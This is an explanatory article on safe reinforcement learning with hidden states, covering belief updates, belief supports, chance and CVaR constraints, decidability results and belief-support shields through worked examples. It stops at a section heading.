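# Safe reinforcement learning when the state is hidden: belief constraints, chance constraints and robust predictive control

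## The setting: acting safely when the state is hidden

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent, a program that chooses actions, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain states, such as a collision, an overdose or a fall, either always or with high probability. Stricter versions require this while the agent is still learning.

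Standard safe reinforcement learning often assumes full access to the state, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, but many real controllers lack that access. An automated insulin pump works from a glucose sensor, but the effect of the next dose also depends on meals that the sensor does not register and on earlier insulin that has not yet acted. The same dose at the same reading can therefore be harmless one day and dangerous another. Liu, Chen and colleagues use glucose control as a test case for this reason.

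### From visible to hidden states

The basic model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it can be as simple as a table with one action per state, because the agent always knows the current state, even though it may be uncertain what an action will do.

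A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops the MDP's assumption that the agent observes the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). The first four items are those of an MDP. Ω is the set of observations the agent can receive instead of the state itself, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′.

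The agent can base its actions only on its history, (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains every observation so far and every action in between. In the most general sense, a policy assigns each possible history a probability distribution over actions. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) states its learning problem over all such policies. Histories grow at every step, so nobody can write such a policy down as a table, and some summary has to replace the history.

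### The belief and its update

The standard summary of the agent's past actions and observations is the belief, a probability distribution b over the states, where b(s) is the probability of state s given that history. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic because, once the agent has computed it correctly, the earlier actions and observations add no further information about the current state.

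After each action a and observation o, the agent updates b by Bayes' rule, in three steps.

1. Predict. Push the old belief through the transition function: p(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).
2. Weight. Multiply each predicted probability by the probability of the observation in that state: O(s′, a, o) p(s′).
3. Normalise. Divide by the sum of these products over all states, so that the result b′ sums to one.

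In one line,

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where the denominator is the probability of receiving o at all, given the old belief and the action.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. When the robot tries to move east, it does so with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west. If it runs into the end of the row, it stays put. The robot starts with probability 1/3 on each non-goal square and moves east. The prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four squares. The robot does not see the goal, so the weighting step sets the third probability to zero, and normalising gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If the robot moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so most of the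 probability is now at the east end of the row because the robot has not seen the goal.

The update requires knowing T and O, which are often unknown in practice. Liu and colleagues give this as one reason to avoid explicit beliefs. The exact update can also require too much computation. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) lists two common approximations: the Kalman filter, which in its basic form tracks a mean and a variance, and the particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of sample states.

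### What the agent can rule out

A coarser summary keeps only the states that have positive probability and forgets how much each one has. This set is the belief support, written B. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, define its update after action a and observation o as

B′ = { s′ : some s in B has T(s, a, s′) > 0, and O(s′, a, o) > 0 }.

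(They let the observation depend only on the new state, which makes no essential difference.) The new set contains every state that the action could have reached from some state in B and in which the observation could have occurred. The designer needs to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities. For a new machine with no failure statistics, that is much easier to know.

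Omitting a transition that can happen is more dangerous than listing one that never does. After an omission, the true state can drop out of B, and every later conclusion about safety then rests on a set that does not contain it. Listing a transition that never happens makes B larger than necessary, so the agent may be overcautious. The number of possible sets is also a problem, because a model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, which is 1,023 for ten states and more than a billion for thirty.

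### Two corridors and a pit

A small example shows the difference between the two summaries. A robot stands before two corridors, left and right. One contains a pit, and each is equally likely to contain it. The robot may look, enter a corridor, or stop. Looking moves neither the robot nor the pit, and it produces a reading that indicates which corridor has the pit. Each reading is correct 90 percent of the time, whichever corridor has the pit, and errors are independent across readings. Entering the corridor without the pit completes the task. Stopping ends the run with neither success nor failure.

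Suppose the first reading is "left". The prediction step leaves the belief unchanged because the pit does not move. Weighting gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for a pit on the left and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for a pit on the right, which normalise to 0.900 and 0.100. A second "left" multiplies these by 0.9 and 0.1 again, giving 0.81 and 0.01, so the probability that the pit is on the left is 0.988 after normalising. A third gives 0.729 and 0.001, which raises that probability to 0.9986.

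| Agreeing readings | Probability that the pit is where they put it | Risk of the pit on entering the other corridor | Belief support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 (no reading yet) | 0.5 | left, right |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | left, right |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.012 | left, right |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.0014 | left, right |

Each contrary reading cancels an agreeing one, so the probability is 9ᵈ / (9ᵈ + 1), where d is the number of agreeing readings minus the number of contrary ones. When the first two readings disagree, which happens 18 percent of the time, the probability returns to one half.

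The last column never changes because either reading can occur with the pit in either corridor, so the support update never rules out a position, however often the robot looks. After ten agreeing readings, the chance that they are wrong is about one in 3.5 billion, but the support still contains both positions. Approximating the belief can produce the opposite error. If a particle filter holds 100 independent samples from the belief after three agreeing readings, there is about an 87 percent chance that none of them has the pit in the less likely corridor. A planner that uses only those samples will then compute a risk of zero.

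All these figures hold only if the errors are independent. If dirt on the lens causes the mistakes, the second and third looks repeat the first, and the belief should stay near 0.9.

The example is based on the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, in which an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Listening identifies the tiger's side correctly 85 percent of the time. The agent receives a reward of −1 for listening, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and +10 for opening the correct door. The optimal long-run policy listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then opens the opposite door. When listening is only 65 percent reliable, the policy waits for a difference of five.

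In a POMDP, looking and listening are ordinary actions rather than a separate information-gathering class, because nearly every action changes the world and also reveals something about it. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a robot may discover a dead end by moving forward and crashing. An agent under a safety rule has to detect the dead end without crashing. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, treat information gathering as a separate task alongside reaching the goal and staying safe. They argue that planners struggle to search for all three together because the tasks have conflicting time scales.

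### Why the rule cannot refer to the true state

An observer with a map can check after any run whether the robot followed the rule "never enter the corridor with the pit". The robot cannot check this before acting because it doesn't know which corridor has the pit. A policy must choose the same action (or the same odds, if it randomises) in any two worlds that have produced the same history. After three readings of "left", for example, the robot must act the same way whether the pit is on the left or the right. The rule requires different actions in these two cases, so no policy can comply in both.

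A usable safety condition must be defined on the belief or on the set of possible states. Applying the rule only to the most probable state ignores how uncertain that state is. One reading of "left" and three readings of "left" give the same most probable state, so the rule would permit entry into the right corridor in both cases, although the risk is 10 percent after one reading and 0.14 percent after three. Designers disagree over whether the condition should cover every possible state or only most of the probability.

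The policy also has to use more than the latest observation. In the corridor example, a deterministic rule that maps the latest reading to an action can look forever, stop, or enter based on a single reading, and if it enters, at least one entry in ten ends in the pit. It cannot wait for a second agreeing reading because it has no record of the first.

A rule that acts only on the current observation can earn arbitrarily less than one that sees the state. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, proves this with an example that has two actions and two states that look the same. In each state, the right action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, where the other action is right. The wrong action earns −R and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that sees the state earns R at every step. A deterministic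 policy that sees only the shared observation has to repeat one action forever, so it earns R at most once and −R at every step after that. Choosing at random raises the average to zero, which is still R less per step, and R can be arbitrarily large.

That result concerns reward. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that concerns only safety. It is stricter than the corridors example because the robot must be safe in every case. A robot flies towards a wall seven steps away with two openings, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. It starts at an unknown height between 0 and 6 and can change its height by at most 1 per step. After one step, a beacon reports the robot's height with an error of exactly +1 or −1, and the robot never learns which. From then on, it sees only its distance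 to the wall.

The task is easy for a robot with memory. It stores the reading, adds each later movement to it, and moves until the total is 1.5. Its true height is then either 0.5 or 2.5, and there is an opening at both, so it gets through without learning its true height.

The task is impossible without memory. Once the robot has passed the beacon, its moves can depend only on its distance to the wall, so their sum is the same whatever the beacon reported. Only the move made at the beacon can respond to the reading, and it can correct by at most 1 in either direction. Safety requires the corrected number to land between 1 and 2, so this move can handle readings from a range of length at most 3. The readings that leave both errors possible cover a range of length 4, so the move cannot handle them all.

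The stored number is useful only for what it implies about the height. Pan and colleagues point out that if the robot's designer replaced the two possible heights, 0.5 and 2.5, with the whole interval between them, the set would include stretches of solid wall and the proof of safety would fail. A summary may safely include impossible states, but if it includes too many, the designer cannot prove any action safe. A small summary also does not always exist. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) note in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* that a policy that must reach a goal with probability one and never enter a bad state can need memory exponential in the number of states.

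### A position on a line

Pumps, vehicles and aircraft have states that vary continuously, and for these a second example is more useful than the corridors. A cart moves along a line. Its position x changes by

x⁺ = x + u + w,

where x⁺ is the next position, u is the movement the controller commands and w is a disturbance such as wind or slip. The controller does not see x. It receives

y = x + v,

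where v is the error of the sensor. The safety limit is |x| ≤ 2.

The limit applies to x, so a controller that checks |y| ≤ 2 checks the wrong quantity. If the sensor error never exceeds some bound V, the true position can lie anywhere within V of the reading, so the cart can be outside the limit even when the reading is just inside it.

Suppose also that the disturbance never exceeds a bound W, and let X be the interval of positions that the history has not ruled out. The update, which has the same form as the one for belief supports, shifts X by u, widens it by W on each side, and keeps only the part within V of the new reading. Readings can therefore shrink the set of possible states, which they never do in the corridors. The difference comes from the bounds, not from continuity. If v followed a normal distribution, which gives every error some probability, no reading would rule out any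 position, just as in the corridors. A controller that plans several steps ahead has no future readings to narrow the interval with, so predictive control uses tubes, which are sequences of sets around a planned path that are certain to contain the true path.

### What carries over from the visible case

When the state is visible, designers have three usual ways to make a learning agent safe. They can subtract a penalty from the reward for unsafe states. They can set up a constrained MDP, which *CSPO* (2026) defines in the standard way as having one or more cost functions of the state, action and next state, each with a limit on its expected discounted total. Or they can add a shield, a component that removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. According to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lagrangian methods, which enforce a cost limit through an automatically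 adjusted penalty, often work well, but unlike shields, they cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time.

When the state is hidden, a penalty doesn't directly set how much risk the agent takes. An agent that could see the tiger would open the other door whatever the penalty. An agent that can only hear it opens a door after hearing the tiger two more times on one side than the other, when the chance of meeting it is still about 3 percent. That risk follows from the reward of 10 for the safe door and the penalties of 1 for listening and 100 for meeting the tiger, rather than being set directly. A designer who wants a different risk has to adjust those numbers until the agent's behavior produces it.

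A limit on average cost still has meaning when the state is hidden, because the average can be taken over the hidden states too. But the agent can no longer look up the cost of an action, and the policies that satisfy the limit may depend on the whole history. Learning algorithms commonly shorten the history to a window of recent steps. Zaccaria and colleagues show that this distorts the costs as well as the rewards, so a policy that respects the limit in the shortened model can exceed it in the real one.

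A shield for a visible state is in effect a table that lists the permitted actions for each state. When the state is hidden, the agent doesn't know which row to use. The table can instead have a row for each belief support, the set of states the agent may be in, provided that it can be computed. With n states, it can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 rows. Giving the agent the support as an extra input does not replace the shield, because the support contains nothing about where an action may lead. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that agents with the support but no shield still made unsafe choices during training.

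## Choosing the safety condition: every possible state, or most of the probability

After three agreeing readings, the corridor robot can enter with a risk of 0.0014, but its belief support still contains both positions of the pit. Whether it may enter depends on the safety condition its designer chose. These conditions differ in what they count (states, steps, whole runs, costs, future beliefs), so a policy can meet one condition with a 5 percent limit and fail another with the same limit.

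Below, F is the set of failure states, such as being in the pit, and Pr(· | b, π) is the probability of an event when the agent starts from belief b and follows policy π.

### Safe in every possible state

Under the all-states condition, an agent with belief support B may take action a only if

T(s, a, s′) = 0 for every s in B and every s′ in F.

Checking one step is not enough, because an action can leave a car undamaged but moving too fast to stop. The full condition covers the rest of the run:

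Pr(sₜ ∈ F for some t | b, π) = 0.

In a finite model, this means that no possible run fails, because any failure occurs after finitely many steps and every finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability.

An agent can usually satisfy this condition by doing nothing, so designers often add a goal. Junges and colleagues call a policy winning from a belief if it reaches the bad states with probability zero and the goal states with probability one. They show that whether a belief has a winning policy depends only on its support. Reaching the goal with probability one is slightly weaker than reaching it in every run. A robot that keeps looking until one side leads by two readings could see "left, right, left, right" forever and never reach the goal, but the probability of that is zero.

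The corridors have no winning policy. Since the support always contains both positions of the pit, the robot may only look or stop.

### Limits on the probability of failure

A chance constraint replaces zero with a small number. Applied at each step, it requires

Σₛ bₜ(s) Σ_{s′∈F} T(s, aₜ, s′) ≤ δ

for the current belief bₜ and the chosen action aₜ, after every history. Applied to the whole run, it limits the execution risk, the probability that the agent fails at any time:

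er(b, π) = Pr(sₜ ∈ F for some t | b, π) ≤ Δ.

Santana, Thiebaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived execution risk for POMDPs. Planners can compute it recursively over future beliefs.

Limiting the probability of failure at each step also limits the probability of failure over the whole run, by the union bound. Let Eₜ be the event that the agent fails at step t. The probability that the agent fails at least once in N steps is at most Pr(E₁) + Pr(E₂) + … + Pr(E_N), because a run with several failures counts several times towards the sum but only once towards the probability. If every term is at most δ, this probability is at most Nδ.

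Conversely, an execution risk of at most Δ guarantees only that the probability of failing at any particular step, calculated from the start, is also at most Δ. A policy with Δ = 0.05 may still bring the agent, in 5 percent of runs, into a position where it is certain to fail, which a per-step limit would forbid.

In the corridors, if the robot enters as soon as one side leads by d readings, its risk is r = 1 / (9ᵈ + 1). Each look moves the lead in the right direction by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. When the robot stops, the lead is d in the right direction with probability 1 − r and d in the wrong direction with probability r. The average final lead is therefore d(1 − 2r), and the average number of looks is d(1 − 2r) / 0.8.

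| Lead required | Risk per crossing | Average looks per crossing | Risk over 20 crossings | Average looks over 20 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.88 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.0122 | 2.44 | 0.22 | 49 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 3.74 | 0.027 | 75 |

The last two columns assume twenty separate pairs of corridors with independent pits and readings. A robot that requires a lead of two keeps the probability of falling within 0.0122 at every crossing, but its probability of falling at least once on the whole trip is 0.22 (the union bound gives 0.24). If the designer wants the probability for the whole trip to be at most 0.05, the union bound allows 0.0025 per crossing, which requires a lead of three and about 50% more looks.

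### Limits on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning mostly uses a limit on expected discounted cost. With a non-negative cost function C, a discount factor γ and a limit ĉ, it requires

E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ĉ.

Markov's inequality turns a limit on average cost into a limit on the probability of high cost. Let X be the total cost of a run, which is nonnegative. Runs with X ≥ k contribute at least k · Pr(X ≥ k) to the average, so Pr(X ≥ k) ≤ E[X] / k for any k > 0. If costs are not discounted and every failure costs at least 1, limiting the average cost to 0.05 therefore keeps the probability of failure at or below 0.05.

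Discounting weakens the guarantee because a failure at step t counts as only γᵗ toward the limit. With γ = 0.99, the same limit guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.14 by step 100. By step 300 the bound exceeds one, so it no longer restricts the probability.

When the designer wants to keep total cost within a budget rather than avoid a single failure, average cost can be a poor guide even without discounting. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) notes that limits on the average can miss rare runs with very high cost. For visible states, it instead studies the condition Pr(Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ, which keeps the discounted total cost within the budget d with probability at least 1 − δ. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues,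 2018) gives a simple example with rewards. One policy yields 10,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while another yields 100 with probability 0.99. The first has the higher average, 100 against 99, but yields nothing in 99% of runs.

A robot can also meet an average limit by randomly mixing a strict rule with a looser one. Suppose the corridor robot tosses a biased coin before its first look, then requires a lead of one with probability 0.43 and a lead of two otherwise. Its average risk is 0.43 × 0.100 + 0.57 × 0.0122 = 0.050, and it needs 1.82 looks on average instead of the 2.44 that a fixed lead of two requires. The mixture meets an average limit of 0.05, and it also meets an execution-risk limit of 0.05 at the start of the run, because that probability includes the coin toss. But in 43 percent of runs the robot knowingly enters with a risk of 0.10. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and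 colleagues note that under a chance constraint, deterministic policies may have arbitrarily worse expected payoff than randomised ones.

Chance observations can have the same effect as the coin. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must choose between two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, rocks cost 10 in wheel damage, and the limit on average cost is 5. The rover has a sensor that is right 80 percent of the time. If it detects rocks in tunnel A, the expected cost of that tunnel rises to 8. The optimal policy can still be to drive in, because runs in which the sensor finds no rocks have an expected cost of only 2, which keeps the average over all runs at 5. In the worked example, this policy earns a reward of 12, compared with 10 for choosing the other tunnel at the start.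 Ho and colleagues call this behavior "stochastic self-destruction".

It also causes trouble for an agent that replans. In the rover example, once such an agent has detected the rocks, it applies the limit of 5 afresh and switches to the other tunnel, earning less than if it had chosen that tunnel at the start. Ho and colleagues propose applying the limit after every history to the sum of the expected cost of the actions already taken and the expected cost of the rest of the run. Deterministic policies are then sufficient, and the rover avoids the rocky tunnel. In the corridors, this version with a limit of 0.05 rules out entering on a lead of one, with or without a coin toss, so the robot needs its 2.44 looks.

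### A limit on future beliefs

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object to a different kind of averaging, over the observations the agent might receive. Suppose an action leads to one of three equally likely observations, after which the agent is safe with probability 0.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The average is 0.7, so a chance constraint that requires safety with probability at least 0.7 permits the action, although one time in three it leaves the agent with a 0.9 probability of being unsafe.

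Their condition has two parameters. Write b(F) for the probability that b gives to the failure states. Over the next L steps, the agent must satisfy

Pr( bₜ(F) ≤ δ for t = k, …, k + L | bₖ, π ) ≥ 1 − ε.

(They state δ as a minimum probability of safety rather than a maximum risk.) δ limits the risk within each belief, and ε limits how often the agent may reach a belief whose risk exceeds that limit. In the three-observation example with δ = 0.3, setting ε = 0 forbids the action and setting ε = 1/3 permits it.

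Together, δ and ε also bound the execution risk. b(F) exceeds δ in at most a fraction ε of runs, and in the others each step adds at most δ to the risk, so the risk over N steps is at most ε + Nδ. Conversely, if the execution risk is at most Δ, then b(F) exceeds δ in at most a fraction Δ/δ of runs. This is because, given the belief when b(F) first exceeds δ, the agent has failed with probability more than δ.

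Zhitnikov and Indelman criticize the ordinary chance constraint for becoming harder to meet as the horizon grows, and count it as an advantage that their own condition does not. But the risk does grow, since a robot that makes twenty risky crossings is more likely to fall than one that makes one. How much of this growth their condition misses depends on the kind of failure. If a drone passes too close to a building and flies on, its later beliefs no longer include the violation, so the risk over the run can grow with N. If failure is permanent, the belief accumulates the probability of having failed, and the execution risk is at most ε + δ whatever the horizon. If the agent also notices at once whether it has failed, b(F) is always 0 or 1, and the condition reduces to a limit of ε on execution risk. This is the case for a corridor robot that notices its fall, so with ε = 0 it is never allowed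 to enter.

The condition speeds up planning because the planner tests it on sampled sequences of future observations and can stop as soon as the outcome is settled. With 100 sequences and ε = 0.05, the planner accepts a policy after 95 have passed or rejects it after six have failed. In simulated navigation and tracking, Zhitnikov and Indelman report much faster planning than with a chance-constrained baseline and equal performance on collisions.

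### How bad the failure is

A probability of failure treats a scratch and a wreck alike. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, use the standard definition

CVaR_α(X) = min over w of { w + E[max(X − w, 0)] / α }.

When α = 1, this is the ordinary average, and limiting it is the expected-cost constraint. As α approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible cost, so the constraint approaches the all-states condition.

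A limit CVaR_α(X) ≤ d implies E[X] ≤ d, because the average of the worst outcomes is at least the average of all outcomes. It also implies Pr(X > d) ≤ α, because if more than a fraction α of outcomes exceeded d, the worst fraction α would all exceed d, and so would their average. The chance constraint Pr(X > d) ≤ α does not imply the CVaR limit, because it does not bound how far X can exceed d.

If failure causes a loss of 1 and happens with probability p, CVaR_α is p/α, or 1 when p is larger than α. Limiting CVaR to 0.5 at α = 0.1 is then the same as a chance constraint of 0.05, so CVaR adds nothing when all failures are equally bad. It does distinguish between two routes that both fail with probability 0.01 but with damage of 1 on one and 100 on the other. At α = 0.05, their CVaR values are 0.2 and 20. For collision avoidance, Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore apply CVaR to the distance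 by which the robot strays outside the safe region. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a trader who worries about the size of the total loss, for whom a chance constraint on states would be unnatural.

Pariente and Indelman compare three quantities to which planners can apply CVaR. In the corridor example, α = 0.1, a fall counts as a loss of 1, and the robot enters on a lead of one.

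- Applied to the total cost of the run, CVaR is 1, because the worst tenth of runs all end in the pit. Planning with it is hard, since the planner must track the whole distribution of total costs.
- Applied at each step to the value of the next belief (iterated CVaR), it is only 0.1. The first look gives "left" or "right", the average risk of entering is 0.1 either way, and there is no worse belief to guard against.
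- Applied to the immediate cost over the states in the current belief, it is 1 again, because the robot treats the worst tenth of its belief as if it were the truth.

*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) adapts three standard planners to the iterated form and reports lower tail risk than their risk-neutral versions on benchmark problems. However, its error bound grows by a factor of 1/α with each remaining step, or 10 billion over ten steps at α = 0.1. Pariente and Indelman propose the version for the immediate cost, which works with any existing planner because only the cost calculation changes. Its error from approximating the belief includes the factor 1/α only once. But it changes the objective without setting a limit, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the cost in the worst tenth of the belief.

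### The case for each demand

The all-states condition is useful when nobody knows the probabilities, because the support doesn't depend on them. Junges and colleagues point out that the set of beliefs from which an agent can win doesn't either. If every step is safe in every possible state, any number of steps is safe, whereas any fixed positive risk per crossing adds up until failure is almost certain. At a lead of two, for example, the corridor robot has an even chance of having fallen by crossing 57. The all-states condition also means that nobody has to decide how many falls are acceptable.

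The objection to requiring safety in every possible state is that it can forbid everything. Ho and colleagues call worst-case constraints overly conservative for problems with inherent state uncertainty. In the corridor example, such a constraint keeps the robot from entering no matter how many readings agree.

Designers who require safety in every possible state usually declare some outcomes impossible, which often amounts to an unstated chance constraint. For example, bounding a normally distributed sensor error at three standard deviations rules out errors that occur in 0.27 percent of readings. Over 1,000 independent readings, the probability that at least one exceeds the bound is 0.93. The guarantee therefore weakens as the horizon grows, as it would under any other per-step limit. An all-states claim is worth more when the bound has a physical reason, such as a valve that cannot open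 further or a range sensor that cannot return an echo from empty space.

A chance constraint lets the robot act, but it relies on the model being accurate. If the readings are correct 80 percent of the time rather than the assumed 90, the risk at a lead of two is 0.059 rather than 0.012, about five times as high. At a lead of three it is 0.0154 rather than 0.0014, eleven times as high. A stricter risk limit requires more readings to reach a larger lead, where the same error in the model understates the risk by a larger factor.

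The designer also has to choose the limit, and in doing so judges how bad a failure is, intentionally or not. Moving from a lead of one to a lead of two takes 1.44 more looks and lowers the risk by 0.088, which is worthwhile if a fall is worse than about 16 looks. Moving from two to three is worthwhile only if a fall is worse than about 120 looks. A designer who sets the limit at 0.0122 has in effect judged a fall to be as bad as somewhere between 16 and 120 looks. The unit matters as well. Even with a limit of 0.001 per robot per day, a fleet of 1,000 independent robots operating at that limit has at least one failure on most days.

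### When the two demands meet

For pure avoidance in a finite model, a sufficiently strict chance constraint can be met only if the all-states condition can. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revelations* that if policies can make the probability of staying safe forever arbitrarily close to one, some policy makes it exactly one. Their proof treats chance as an opponent of the agent. If no policy is certain to be safe, the opponent can always force a failure without visiting any belief support twice. A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, so the failure takes at most that many steps. Every policy therefore fails with probability at least β to the power 2ⁿ − 1, where β is the smallest positive probability in the model.

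A limit below that number is equivalent to demanding certainty, but the number is far too small to be useful in practice. With ten states and β = 0.1, it is 10⁻¹⁰²³.

The equivalence no longer holds once a goal is added, as in the corridor example. By requiring a large enough lead, the robot can make its probability of reaching the far end without falling arbitrarily close to one, but no policy makes it exactly one.

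With continuous states, the answer depends on whether the errors are bounded. Suppose the cart must stay within |x| ≤ 2, the sensor error is at most 0.2, the disturbance is at most 0.1, and the controller has only the latest reading y. After a movement u, the true position is within 0.3 of y + u, so the all-states condition requires |y + u| ≤ 1.7. If both errors are uniformly distributed within their bounds, a chance constraint permits a slightly larger |y + u|. The table compares this case with normally distributed errors of the same variance.

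| Permitted risk δ | Largest permitted \|y + u\|, bounded uniform errors | Largest permitted \|y + u\|, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 0.001 | 1.71 | 1.60 |
| 0.000001 | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| 0 | 1.70 | nothing permitted |

At a permitted risk of 5 percent, the shape of the error distribution hardly affects the cart's safe range. As the permitted risk falls, the range under bounded errors levels off at the all-states limit, while the range under normal errors keeps shrinking until no movement is safe. With bounded errors, requiring safety in every possible state reduces the cart's range by only 0.09 compared with allowing a 5 percent risk, so there is little reason not to require it.

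A sensor that sometimes gives certainty has a similar effect. Suppose one look in twenty gives the corridor robot an unmistakable view of the pit. The support then eventually shrinks to a single position, and a robot that waits for this moment enters safely after 20 looks on average. The all-states condition now allows the task and rules out only the faster solution, with 3.74 looks and a risk of 0.0014. In *Revealing POMDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) study models in which the agent learns the exact state with positive probability at every step. They prove that if policies in such a model can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to one, some policy succeeds with probability one, even when the task includes a goal. The wait can be long if we assume only that the agent keeps learning the exact state from time to time. Under this weaker assumption, Belly and colleagues construct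 a model with n + 2 states where the agent can first learn the exact state after 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

### What a computer can decide

Requiring safety in every possible state is stricter than requiring it for most of the probability, but easier to check. Deciding whether some policy avoids the bad states and reaches the goal with probability one is EXPTIME-complete, as Junges and colleagues note. An algorithm can always decide it in time exponential in a polynomial of the model's size, but no algorithm can do so in polynomial time in general. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) reports the same complexity for staying safe forever with probability one. The standard method builds an ordinary MDP whose states are the belief supports and solves it. If the designer restricts the search to policies that use only the current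 observation, the problem of reaching the goal with probability one becomes NP-complete, according to *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015). This restriction misses every solution that needs memory.

Once the probabilities matter, the general infinite-horizon problem is undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer for every model. This covers finding the policy with the highest long-run reward, and it covers computing the highest probability of reaching a goal, even approximately. Asadi and colleagues compare general POMDPs with those whose sensor sometimes reveals the state:

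| Question about reaching a goal | General POMDP | Sensor sometimes reveals the state |
|---|---|---|
| Can a policy reach it with probability one? | EXPTIME-complete | in EXPTIME |
| Can policies come arbitrarily close to probability one? | undecidable | in EXPTIME |
| What is the highest achievable probability, approximately? | undecidable | in EXPTIME |

In the middle row, avoiding failure is easier than reaching a goal. Belly and colleagues show that if safety can be brought arbitrarily close to certain, it can be made certain. An algorithm that checks whether safety can be made certain therefore also checks whether it can be brought arbitrarily close to certain.

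Belief supports make the strict problem solvable, but they don't help with questions about partial success. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example that amounts to a machine with a possible hidden defect. A sound machine runs forever, a defective one eventually fails, and the two look the same until then. The true probability of surviving forever is positive. But as long as the machine runs, the belief support is {sound, defective}, so failure is possible at every step. In an MDP built on supports, each step carries a fresh chance of failure, so the machine is certain to fail eventually.

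Undecidability arises when the number of steps is unlimited. Over a fixed number of steps there are only finitely many histories, so a computer can in principle check any chance constraint. When rewards are discounted, a fixed number of steps also approximates an infinite run, and Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues show how to calculate the number needed for a chosen error. Their formula gives 117 steps for rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and an error of 0.1. With two actions and two observations, 117 steps allow 4¹¹⁷ histories, so practical planners look fewer steps ahead or examine only a sample of histories.

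## Blocking every action that could fail in some possible state

A designer can enforce the all-states condition on a learning agent by computing, before training, which actions are acceptable in each belief support. During training, a belief-support shield tracks the current support and removes all other actions from the agent's choices. The shield works with any learning algorithm that picks from a list of actions.

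### Building the shield

Suppose the rule is to avoid the failure states and reach a goal. The construction lists the belief supports, which are the sets of states the system might be in, and removes those from which no policy can guarantee that the rule is met.

1. Start from the initial support. For every action, and every observation that could follow it, compute the next support and add it to the list. Continue until no new supports appear.
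2. Delete every support that contains a failure state.
3. Delete every support that has no usable action left. An action is usable if all the supports it could lead to are still on the list. One deletion can take away another support's last usable action, so repeat until nothing changes.
4. Delete every support that contains a state from which the usable actions cannot lead to the goal. Go back to step 3, and stop when neither step deletes anything.

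The remaining supports form the winning region. In each of them, the shield allows an action only if every support that could follow it is also in the region. If the rule is only to avoid failure, the designer can leave out step 4.

Without step 3, the shield would check only one step ahead and would let a car speed up until no action could stop it in time.

Step 4 has to check each state in the support separately. Suppose a door is either stiff or jammed, and the robot cannot tell which. Pushing opens a stiff door half the time but never opens a jammed one. While the door stays shut, the support is {stiff, jammed}, and there is a path from this support to an open door. But if the door is jammed, the robot will push forever. Step 4 also assumes that the agent can tell when it has reached the goal.

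### Why the probabilities do not matter

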